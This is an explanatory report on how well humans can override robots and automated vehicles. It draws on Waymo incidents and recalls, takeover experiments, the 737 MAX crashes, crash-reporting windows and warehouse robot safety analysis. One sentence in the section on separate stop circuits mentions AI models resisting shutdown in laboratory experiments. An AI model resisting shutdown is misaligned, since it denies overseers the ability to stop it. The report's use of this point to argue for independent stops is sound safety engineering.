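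Body camera video released a month earlier had shown an example of such interference. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews, and a Dallas County deputy constable had to get in and move it, as DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. If the car had had a human driver, the deputy could have shouted or waved at them to move.

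The steps and times are better documented for a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A Waymo picking up a passenger near the scene tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander pleaded with the car to go, to no effect. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a bystander's video and Waymo's account to reconstruct what followed.

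| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Video begins, with the car already blocking the road | 0 s |
| Police officer arrives | 30 s |
| Officer scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo, gains access and gets in | 60 s |
| Officer, in contact with Waymo, switches off the automation and drives into a parking garage | just under 2 min |

Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The officer needed about a minute and a half of that, which is quick for a procedure that involves a phone, a code and a conversation with a stranger. But conditions were favourable, because an officer was close by and Waymo answered at once. During the San Francisco power cut, a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Even in Austin, the override came too late for the ambulance, which found another route. Police said the delay had no serious consequences.

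Moving a car can take much longer. In August 2025, the California Highway Patrol was directing traffic to reverse along a freeway near a grass fire, but a Waymo could not do so. An officer spent about 30 minutes moving it to a park-and-ride lot, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch. That time includes both gaining control and the journey, so it isn't directly comparable with the Austin figure.

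It is hard to say how common these cases are. Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). That is about two a week, but the count includes complaints of every kind, and many incidents probably go unreported. San Francisco officials told CNN that stalled robotaxis frequently need police help. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

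A small fraction of rides can still be too many if those cars are blocking ambulances. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that any driverless system that can't handle lights and sirens in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves it can. But Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if so, removing them would probably lead to more injuries elsewhere. Keeping them away from emergency scenes would preserve most of the benefit, provided someone can quickly alert the fleet's operator to each scene.

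### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area six times in April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two possible causes of a car entering a construction zone. The car might fail to recognise the zone, so it doesn't detect the order to stay out. Or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, in which case it may well detect the order but give it too little weight.

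Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

The next day, Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. During a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls finding the manoeuvre confusing the first time but staying behind the patrol car, as most drivers would. On I-280, a Waymo tried to pass. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Video described by Potter in *Waymo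 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and the officer succeeded only by using the patrol car as an obstacle.

Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

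Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume. Rides on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million a week. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

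Waymo's own counts make it hard to accept its description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Its recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, and the spring incidents came to 13 in 38 days. The fleet grew by about 16 per cent between the two periods, and freeway mileage for each period is not public, so the risk per mile may have fallen somewhat, but the first fix clearly did not solve the problem.

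On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One is for the closed freeway lanes, and the other is for intersections where a person directs traffic. There, a car could stop for an officer's hand signal but not stay stopped, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面, in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A federal report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut describes a crash that fits this account, but nothing in the description confirms that it is the same one. In May 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, moved off once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with another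 car at 8 mph (13 km/h). Nobody reported an injury.

A human driver stopped by an officer knows that the officer is still there when a passing lorry blocks the view. The factory standard ISO 13850 keeps an emergency stop in force until someone deliberately resets it. A robotaxi can't follow that rule exactly, because the officer may walk away without waving it on, and it would then wait for ever. It could instead stay stopped and ask a remote worker whether the officer has gone.

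Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280, but it had no such fix for closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that as of 30 November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and the DMV has given no date for their return.

### Obeying the wrong person

A robotaxi that is better at following hand signals may also follow those of an impostor. Hogan asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer.

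A robotaxi could not decide whom to obey just by checking for a uniform. Costumes are cheap, and many people with a legitimate reason to direct traffic don't wear a police uniform, including road workers, school crossing guards and passers-by warning drivers about a crash. Human drivers mostly judge by context, such as a broken signal or a nearby accident. They also rely on the law against impersonating an officer, and a robotaxi's cameras would record anyone who broke it.

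A false order to stop usually causes only a delay, although a robber could use one to trap a passenger. The robber wouldn't need a uniform to do this, because anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A false order to go is potentially worse, but the car can still check for cross traffic before it moves. It is therefore reasonable for the car to obey a plausible order to stop from almost anyone, but to follow an order to go only if its own sensors confirm that the way is clear.

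The weakness of this rule is that police sometimes need a car to do something that looks unsafe or illegal, such as reversing along a freeway away from a fire. A car that is hard to trick will probably not do it. A remote worker could resolve this by speaking to the officer, though this would cause some delay.

Getting into the car raises a similar problem, because the QR code that the Austin officer scanned is on the outside, where a thief can scan it too. The safeguard is the Waymo specialist who takes the call and has to decide quickly whether the caller is genuine. The specialist needs to ask enough questions to make the car hard to steal without delaying a real officer during a shooting.

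Commands to many cars at once need the strictest protection. An opinion piece in The Autopian suggests letting emergency services take control of nearby driverless cars and use them to block roads. That could be useful, but anyone who stole the credentials could do the same. An intruder in another country could command every car in a district, whereas a prankster in a reflective vest can mislead only one car at a time, in full view of its cameras. Credentials that expire quickly and work only within a small area would reduce the damage, but they would also exclude some genuine users, such as firefighters from a neighbouring county who never received them.

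### Keeping the stop separate from the software

Even if a robot correctly identifies who may give it orders, its software may crash, freeze or misjudge the situation. A stop function that relies on the same software is then likely to fail just when someone needs it, so a factory robot's emergency button has its own circuit.

Suppose a robot's software fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours, and a separate stop circuit fails on one press in 1,000. The table shows how often the robot would keep running with nobody able to stop it.

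| How the stop is connected | Average time between such failures (hours) |
|---|---|
| Through the main software | 10,000 |
| Separately, but 5 per cent of software failures also disable it | about 200,000 |
| Fully separately | 10 million |

A designer can easily lose the benefit, as the middle row shows. A stop circuit may have its own button and wiring but share a power supply, processor or network connection with the software. Even a small overlap accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, so making the stop circuit itself more reliable would hardly help.

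Separation also makes a stop easier to verify. Engineers can test a simple circuit thoroughly once, whereas a robot's main software may change every few weeks, and any change could break a stop that passes through it. An attacker who takes over the software doesn't automatically gain control of a separate circuit. In laboratory experiments, AI models have sometimes resisted being switched off, which is another reason to put the stop where the software can't disable it.

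Complete separation isn't practical for every machine. A humanoid needs its software to get down safely, and a car at speed needs its steering. One compromise is to give the software a deadline. The stop signal goes to both the software and a separate timer, which cuts the power when it runs out. This does no harm if the robot has already reached its safe state, but otherwise the robot may fall. A humanoid's deadline has to allow time for kneeling or sitting as well as halting. In a car, the timer could apply the brakes instead of cutting the power.

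None of this helps the officer in the road, whose hand signals still depend on the software. A stop button on the outside of the car would avoid that dependence, but any passer-by could press it. Such a button suits a delivery robot on a pavement, which is slow enough to reach and usually safe to leave standing. On a robotaxi, it would mainly help keep a stopped car still, for instance while firefighters work around it. It would not have helped on Interstate 280, where the officer needed to control a moving car from another vehicle.

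## Why do laboratory results differ from deployment?

Most laboratory tests make human override look faster and more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Volunteers know that something will go wrong, it goes wrong within minutes, and they have little else to deal with. However, people sometimes respond more slowly in a simulator than on a real road, because a simulator can't hurt anyone and its controls may be unfamiliar.

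Researchers have good reasons to stage failures in a simulator. If a car's automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, they would have to record about 200,000 hours of driving to observe 20 failures. In a simulator, they can stage those failures in days without endangering anyone.

### Waiting for the fault

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology with a typical set-up. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while volunteers did a memory task. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, the car issued a takeover request, 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The volunteers had been told to drop the task immediately and take control.

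The random interval stopped participants from guessing exactly when a takeover request would come, but they knew to expect one within a minute, whereas the owner of an automated car might go months without one. The instruction to respond promptly also removed any hesitation about whether the warning was genuine. Both the expectation and the instruction make people appear quicker than they would be in their own cars.

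Frequent failures in the laboratory give volunteers practice, and Zhang and colleagues' pooled data show how much a single earlier takeover helps. Frequent failures also keep volunteers suspicious of the machine, because someone who has seen the automation fail three times in ten minutes has good reason to watch it.

Short laboratory sessions miss much of the loss of attention, since most of the loss in Mackworth's volunteers took half an hour to appear. They also don't reproduce the trust that builds up over many uneventful trips, such as those the safety driver made before the Tempe crash.

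### Daylight and a strong signal

*Ozone* (2026) reports a test of a display that points out hazards when eye-tracking suggests the driver has missed them. Ten drivers faced ten simulated emergencies, including sudden braking by the car ahead and vehicles cutting in. The researchers kept the weather and daylight constant so that these would not distort the comparison between driving with and without the display. As a result, the success rate applies only to daytime driving in that weather.

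The researchers also averaged the results over all the drivers and emergencies, which can hide a complete failure that a designer would need to know about. With ten emergencies of equal weight, a 90 per cent success rate could mean that each driver failed once, in a different emergency, or that no driver ever coped with one of the emergencies.

Tests also tend to take place under favourable radio conditions. Fabian and colleagues tested Athena's wireless stop only at short range, and Pagliara and colleagues' operator used a local network with almost no delay. A good connection shortens the measured delay and hides the dropouts that matter most.

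### One alarm or several

In most takeover experiments, one thing goes wrong and one alarm sounds. A real fault can set off several alarms, because several systems may depend on the same failed sensor. The best-documented examples are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could push again 5 seconds later. Two other switches could cut off the motor that moved the tail.

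Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing had pilots assess an unintended nose-down movement in an engineering simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the test moved the tail's stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so it left out the other cockpit effects of the same fault.

| What the pilots noticed | Simulator test | Accident flights |
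|---|---|---|
| Nose moving down | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier force on the control column | Yes | Yes |
| Column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

Boeing assumed, as US guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

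The real crews faced a harder task. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. But the NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt either crew to begin the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first push. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

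The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reached a similar conclusion in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to this sensor fault, without formally validating them. Boeing had also judged repeated pushes to be no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would completely undo each push before the next.

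The panel asked US regulators to review Boeing's figure of 4 seconds for a pilot to react to a runaway tail. ThePrint breaks this down into one second to recognise the failure and three to respond. It reports that a different crew, which flew the same aircraft the day before the Indonesian crash and landed safely, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, or 55 times Boeing's figure.

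Pilots who cut off the motor that moves the tail had to move it with a hand-turned wheel, which could take considerable force at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the wheel in Boeing's simulator did not reproduce that force, so a recovery that looked easy in the simulator might have been exhausting in the air.

### Testing the parts separately

Most experiments measure only part of the total override time. Takeover studies start timing at the request, the Athena test timed a radio link, and a manufacturer's stopping test begins when the stop signal arrives. Each test can be accurate and still leave out the slowest step, which is often noticing the problem.

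Adding up the results of separate tests doesn't fully solve this, because the steps affect one another. For example, a driver who takes over sooner may steer worse.

Testing the automation and its human supervisor separately is also misleading when the supervisor is supposed to catch what the automation misses. Suppose the automation misses one hazard in 100 and the supervisor misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one hazard in 1,000. But suppose 5 per cent of hazards occur in thick fog, where the automation misses 15 per cent and the supervisor 60 per cent. The hazards that both miss in fog then amount to 4.5 per 1,000 hazards overall (0.05 × 0.15 × 0.6), even if the average miss rates are still one in 100 and one in ten. Only testing the two together in fog would reveal this.

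### A takeover with no human in it

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes software for pavement delivery robots. When a robot gets into difficulty, a remote operator can take full control with a joystick. Alternatively, the operator can type a phrase, draw a path on the video or set a speed and direction, and the robot works out the detailed movements.

Ma and colleagues used 29 recorded clips, with no live operator, to measure how much human effort this saves. The software planned a movement for each frame of video, five times a second. A judging program decided that a human would need to step in if more than 10 per cent of the planned path overlapped an obstacle or other impassable ground, or if an AI model found that the plan departed from the path a human operator had taken in the recording.

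Ma and colleagues then had to assume how long each takeover lasts. For some results, they treated takeover as instantaneous, counting it as one frame (0.2 seconds) of human control. For others, they assumed each full takeover lasted 1, 2 or 3 seconds. The table gives the percentage of time a human would be in control. CityWalker is an earlier navigation system that they retrained for comparison.

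| Assumed length of a full takeover | CityWalker | AURA, full takeovers only | AURA with typed instructions | AURA with drawn paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 19.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 s | 40.3 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 s | 54.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 s | 60.7 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 9.7 |

AURA needs less human control than CityWalker under every assumption, so that conclusion looks solid, but the estimates of how much control is needed look unreliable. With full takeovers only, the human's share of the time ranges from 6 to 28 per cent, depending on a number that nobody measured. Typed instructions take more human time than full takeovers if takeover is instantaneous, but less if it lasts a second or more.

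Each instruction also seems to be counted as a single frame of 0.2 seconds, however long a full takeover lasts. Nobody can type a phrase that quickly. If each instruction took 2 seconds, the same number of interventions would occupy the human for about a third of the time instead of an eighth, and typing would save no time.

According to the paper's summary, the system makes takeovers at least 44 per cent less frequent. That figure matches the table's drop in time under human control, from 22.4 to 12.5 per cent. In the same comparison, separate interventions became more frequent, from one every 8.6 seconds to one every 5.9 seconds, so an operator may not feel much relief.

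None of the columns includes a reaction time. The assumed 1 to 3 seconds are how long the human stays in control, and the judge checks each movement before the robot makes it, so the intervention is never late. If a real operator took one second to react, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 1.5 m in that time.

The results look worse than ordinary use would because all 29 clips came from eventful journeys involving pedestrians or obstacles. The robot would need help less often on a quiet pavement. Ma and colleagues left people out because human takeovers add randomness and make it harder to compare software. Their test is useful for that purpose, but it can't show whether a person would have intervened in time.

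A small trial on real pavements covered 16 routes totalling 2.8 km, with the robot connected over a mobile network. With a supervisor ready to step in, the robot was able to complete every route. Humans were in control for 1.73 per cent of the time, and the robot needed about 17 emergency interventions per 100 m.

Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. Even at 0.5 m/s, a robot covers 100 m in 200 seconds. 1.73 per cent of that is about 3.5 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per intervention. That is too short for a person to take over and hand back control, so the count may refer to single frames. If it refers to separate emergencies, the supervisor dealt with one every 6 m and had no chance to become inattentive.

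### Faster on the road

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared 26 people in a driving simulator with 12 others in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. In both settings, drivers received requests on a screen and by recorded voice to take control or hand it to the automation. As in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment on routine takeovers, the requests were frequent but not urgent. The researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

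| | Simulator (s) | Road (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Longest time to take control | 25.75 | 15.41 |
| Median time to hand over control | 4.20 | 3.18 |

Drivers on the road took control about a third faster than drivers in a simulator. At 70 mph, a car travels 46 m in the 1.5 seconds between them. Part of the reason may be that only a real motorway feels dangerous. Eriksson and colleagues think this explains most of the gap, because earlier studies of other tasks in cars found that people responded faster on the road by a similar amount.

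Several other differences could have made the road drivers faster. They could take over by braking or using a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The road drivers had taken extra training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before. A safety driver sat next to them, ready to prompt them, and an experimenter sat behind. With only 12 road drivers, the experiment can't separate these causes.

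Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators have "relative validity", meaning that differences between conditions in a simulator have the same direction on the road, even if the response times don't match. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, but they sorted both sets from shortest to longest before comparing them. Any two sorted lists rise together, so the correlation would be high even if the two sets of times were unrelated. The correlation shows that the times have a similar distribution, including a long tail of slow responses, but not that a condition that is slow in the simulator is also slow on the road.

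The experiment offers one small test of this claim. Taking control took longer than handing it over in the simulator, but was slightly quicker on the road. Both differences are small and may be due to chance or to the touchscreen, but they don't support the claim.

The choice of driver can affect results more than the choice between a simulator and a road. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which the company's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 automation failures on public roads. That is less than a third of the median for the volunteers on the motorway. Google's drivers were watching for failures as their job, while the volunteers could respond to a request at their own pace.

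Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, with company averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' average for published experiments is much longer, at 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators, but it may equally reflect the difference between test drivers and ordinary people. In that case, a carmaker that designed for 1.14 seconds would be relying on customers to take over as quickly as professional test drivers.

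### Which findings transfer

A simulator is usually better at showing which of two conditions is worse than at predicting how many seconds people will need. Holding a phone, for example, should delay a driver both in a simulator and on the road, but the length of the delay may differ because a frightened driver can drop the phone. The long tail of slow responses seen in simulators also seems to occur on real roads. One response in the motorway test took more than 15 seconds, even though conditions were favourable.

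Laboratory rankings are less dependable when the designs being compared depend to different degrees on something the laboratory distorts, such as the driver's alertness. A short session with frequent failures will favour a design that relies on alertness over one that does not, but months of uneventful driving could reverse the result. AURA's typed instructions changed rank for a related reason, because their advantage depended on how long a takeover lasts.

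Absolute times and success rates transfer worst from the laboratory to deployment, and the error can go in either direction. A practised volunteer in a simulator may take over faster than a car owner who has never had a takeover request, but slower than the same volunteer would on a real motorway. A designer therefore can't correct a laboratory figure by adding a standard allowance.

### What 1,000 perfect trials prove

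Athena's radio stop worked in all 1,000 trials in each of five conditions. To see what a result like that shows, suppose that a stop fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were higher than about 0.3 per cent per use, the chance of 1,000 trials without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. After such a run, engineers therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. For other large numbers of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation of this limit.

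| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is probably below (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 |

An upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate still allows many failures in a large fleet. If 3,000 robots each needed an emergency stop once a month, the stop would be used 36,000 times a year and could fail up to 108 times.

The limit also applies only under the tested conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of real uses resemble the test and fail 0.1 per cent of the time, while the other 5 per cent happen amid heavy radio interference and fail 10 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is then about 0.6 per cent, twice the limit that the test seemed to establish. Running more trials without interference would not reveal the problem.

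Repeated presses on one robot are not fully independent. If one unit in 50 leaves the factory with a loose connector, a test of a single unit will probably use a sound one, and pressing its button 1,000 times will not reveal the fault in other units. Twenty presses on each of 50 units would be more informative for the same effort.

Running 1,000 independent trials is much harder with people, because a failure can surprise each volunteer only once and a researcher would therefore need about 1,000 volunteers. If all 20 volunteers in a typical takeover experiment succeed at the first surprise, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

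### What intervention reports count

Real roads provide far more data than any laboratory. Companies that test automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, occasions when the automation switched off or the safety driver took over. But these reports can't show how often override works.

Intervention counts leave out hazards that nobody noticed. Suppose a self-driving car meets 100 hazards it can't handle. An attentive safety driver intervenes in 95 of them, and a less attentive driver intervenes in 60. With the less attentive driver, interventions fall by more than a third, which looks like progress in the software, even though missed hazards rise from 5 to 40. Some of those misses will lead to crashes and appear in other records, but many will end harmlessly by luck and go unrecorded.

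Counts of human interventions include some that nobody needed. A cautious driver who takes over whenever the car hesitates can record many successful interventions without preventing a crash. The count can rise because the car is worse, the driver is more nervous or the company has moved its tests to a busier city.

### Five seconds or thirty

Crash statistics also depend on whether a crash counts against the automation when the driver had already taken over. Usually it does if the automation was on at any time in the last few seconds before impact.

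Tesla uses a 5-second window when it calculates the safety of Full Self-Driving, while NHTSA's crash reporting order uses 30 seconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In June 2026, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's choice of window. They argue that Tesla's methods systematically inflate the apparent safety of the system, which Tesla executives have described as up to ten times safer than a human driver.

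A crash 8 seconds after a takeover counts as an ordinary human crash if the reporting window is 5 seconds, but as a crash involving the automation if the window is 30 seconds. A failed takeover can easily last 8 seconds, since even in experiments some drivers needed more than 20 seconds to regain control.

NHTSA's older data on Autopilot give a rough idea of how many crashes a 5-second window could miss. Drivers seem to have switched off the automated steering without realising it in 55 crashes, 43 of which happened less than 5 seconds later. A 5-second window starting when the steering switched off would miss the other 12, or 22 per cent. Leaving out that share of crashes would make a system five times as safe as a human driver look 6.4 times as safe.

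A long window after each takeover can instead include crashes that have nothing to do with the automation, though this effect is probably small. Suppose that drivers take over 10 million times at 60 mph, and that ordinary driving produces one crash every 500,000 miles. An extra 25 seconds after each takeover would add about 4.2 million miles and about eight unrelated crashes. If even one takeover in 100,000 led to a crash, there would be 100 related crashes.

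The senators also asked whether Tesla misses crashes because it relies on data that the car transmits automatically. A car may send nothing if it has no connection or if the impact breaks its transmitter. Severe crashes are the most likely to break it, so the missing cases could include some of the worst failures of human override.

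## What would make human override more dependable?

Safety engineers disagree about whether human override should count toward a robot's safety target. Some count it as a safety measure that lowers the risk by a stated amount. Others treat it as a last resort behind automatic protection and give it no credit. The choice matters because a company that counts the override can put a less reliable robot into service and still claim to meet the target.

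### The case for automatic protection

Many robot accidents leave no time for a person to act. Where people and robots share a floor, engineers often use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to each person, and the robot slows as that distance shrinks and stops while it still has room to avoid a collision.

Negri (2026), who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, sets such limits in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* for a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 m/s. The robot would slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

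The table shows the gap the robot needs if someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and the robot brakes at 3 m/s², starting 0.1 seconds after the trigger. The last column adds 0.53 seconds, the average human reaction time in Sugimoto's robot-arm experiment.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Gap needed if a sensor triggers the stop (m) | Gap needed if a watching person does (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
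| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

At both of Negri's distance limits, a sensor can stop the robot just in time, but a colleague ready to press the stop button would be too late, even after watching all day without a lapse in attention.

The US Air Force has long used automatic protection in fighter jets such as the F-16. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually checks whether the aircraft can still clear the terrain on a stored map. When the margin is almost gone, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

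The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both tallies are undated, so the higher one may include a later save. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. It would then prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, though this is a forecast, unlike the saves.

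In one save reported by Aviation Week in 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The instructor, flying another jet, radioed the student to recover, but the student couldn't respond, and the software pulled the aircraft up.

Air Combat Command wants the system to activate only when a ground collision is otherwise unavoidable, because pilots might switch it off if it kept interfering. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

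Auto GCAS has an easier task than a robot on a street because the ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### The case for human override

Automatic protection can respond only to hazards that the machine recognises. Negri's target is for the warehouse robot to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, so a robot could miss 1,000 of them and still pass.

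A person may catch a machine's mistake, because people and software tend to make different ones. Cars that share software can all misjudge the same scene. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a December 2025 recall meant to prevent it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that the cars broke school-bus rules ten times as often as human drivers. The cause isn't established, and the cars may have recognised the buses but misjudged what to do.

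People did notice the pattern. Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, and the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during bus hours, but Waymo refused. The request was also an attempted override, and it depended only on Waymo's willingness to comply, not on anyone's reaction time.

People can also repeat the machine's mistake or introduce a new one. Waymo's remote worker introduced one by telling a correctly stopped car that a school bus had no active signals. The argument for human override is strongest when the person has time to look properly and has information that the software lacks.

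### How much credit should the human get?

Chemical plant engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how much each independent safeguard reduces the risk of an accident. They usually count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard, but credit it with no more than a tenfold reduction. Even that credit requires an alarm that doesn't depend on the failed equipment and enough time to respond, typically at least ten minutes.

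By that standard, someone watching a fast robot arm would earn no credit. A remote worker advising a stopped car might earn some, if the worker's view of the scene didn't depend on the software that had failed to interpret it.

Crediting a supervisor with preventing accidents is dangerous when a designer uses that credit to justify weaker automation. Suppose automatic protection misses one hazard in 1,000, and a supervisor has time to act on half of those misses and catches 90 per cent of that half. The supervisor then prevents 45 per cent of the remaining accidents, which is a worthwhile gain. But if the designer assumes that the supervisor will catch 90 per cent of all misses, and so accepts automation that misses ten times as many hazards, the designer will expect one hazard in 1,000 to get through when the real figure is 5.5.

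It therefore seems best to use human override in addition to automatic protection, and to count it as a safeguard only where someone has measured how often it succeeds.

### Finding missing and late stops on paper

Some failures to stop are predictable before a robot moves. The warehouse analysis, which Negri presented at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) workshop in March 2026, uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an MIT method that looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts.

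The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the robot. Next, the analyst considers how each command could cause harm if it is missing, is wrong, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these problems.

These are some of the resulting scenarios for the warehouse robot.

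| Problem | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| No stop command | A passing robot blocks the lidar for 67 ms, just as a person steps into the blind spot |
| No stop command | The lighting changes over three months, and the software's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent |
| Late stop command | 50 robots run in a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 ms |
| Late stop command | 15 people and 8 robots are in view, and the delay reaches 116 ms |
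| Lost emergency stop | Radio interference blocks the message, and the robot's timer doesn't trip |
| Early restart | The software regains confidence while a person is still 0.8 m away |

Most of these problems involve no broken part. In the crowded scene, every component meets its specification, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The delays are short, but a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 36 cm in 180 ms, compared with 4 cm in 22 ms. When the lighting changes, the share of errors rises more than fourfold, from 1.8 to 8.3 per cent.

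To handle lost messages, Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 ms and that the sender repeat any unacknowledged command up to three times. This deals well with random losses, but the four attempts take only about 40 ms, so a burst of interference could block them all. Negri's target of delivering every command within 50 ms is therefore unrealistic over radio. The acknowledgement would still be useful, because a person who knows the robot hasn't received the command can run for the button on the wall.

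The analysis identifies nine unsafe commands, all from the robot's software, but it doesn't examine the operator's actions. In the original design, the operator sees only periodic logs and could hardly know when to step in. Applying the same method to the operator would produce scenarios such as nobody pressing stop because the only screen shows another zone.

The proposed remedies are also untested. In March 2026 the analysis and simulations were still in progress, and Amazon had not scheduled the planned 30-day pilot with ten robots. Negri marks all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this seems to mean only that the design includes something intended to meet each one.

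### Slowing down and asking sooner

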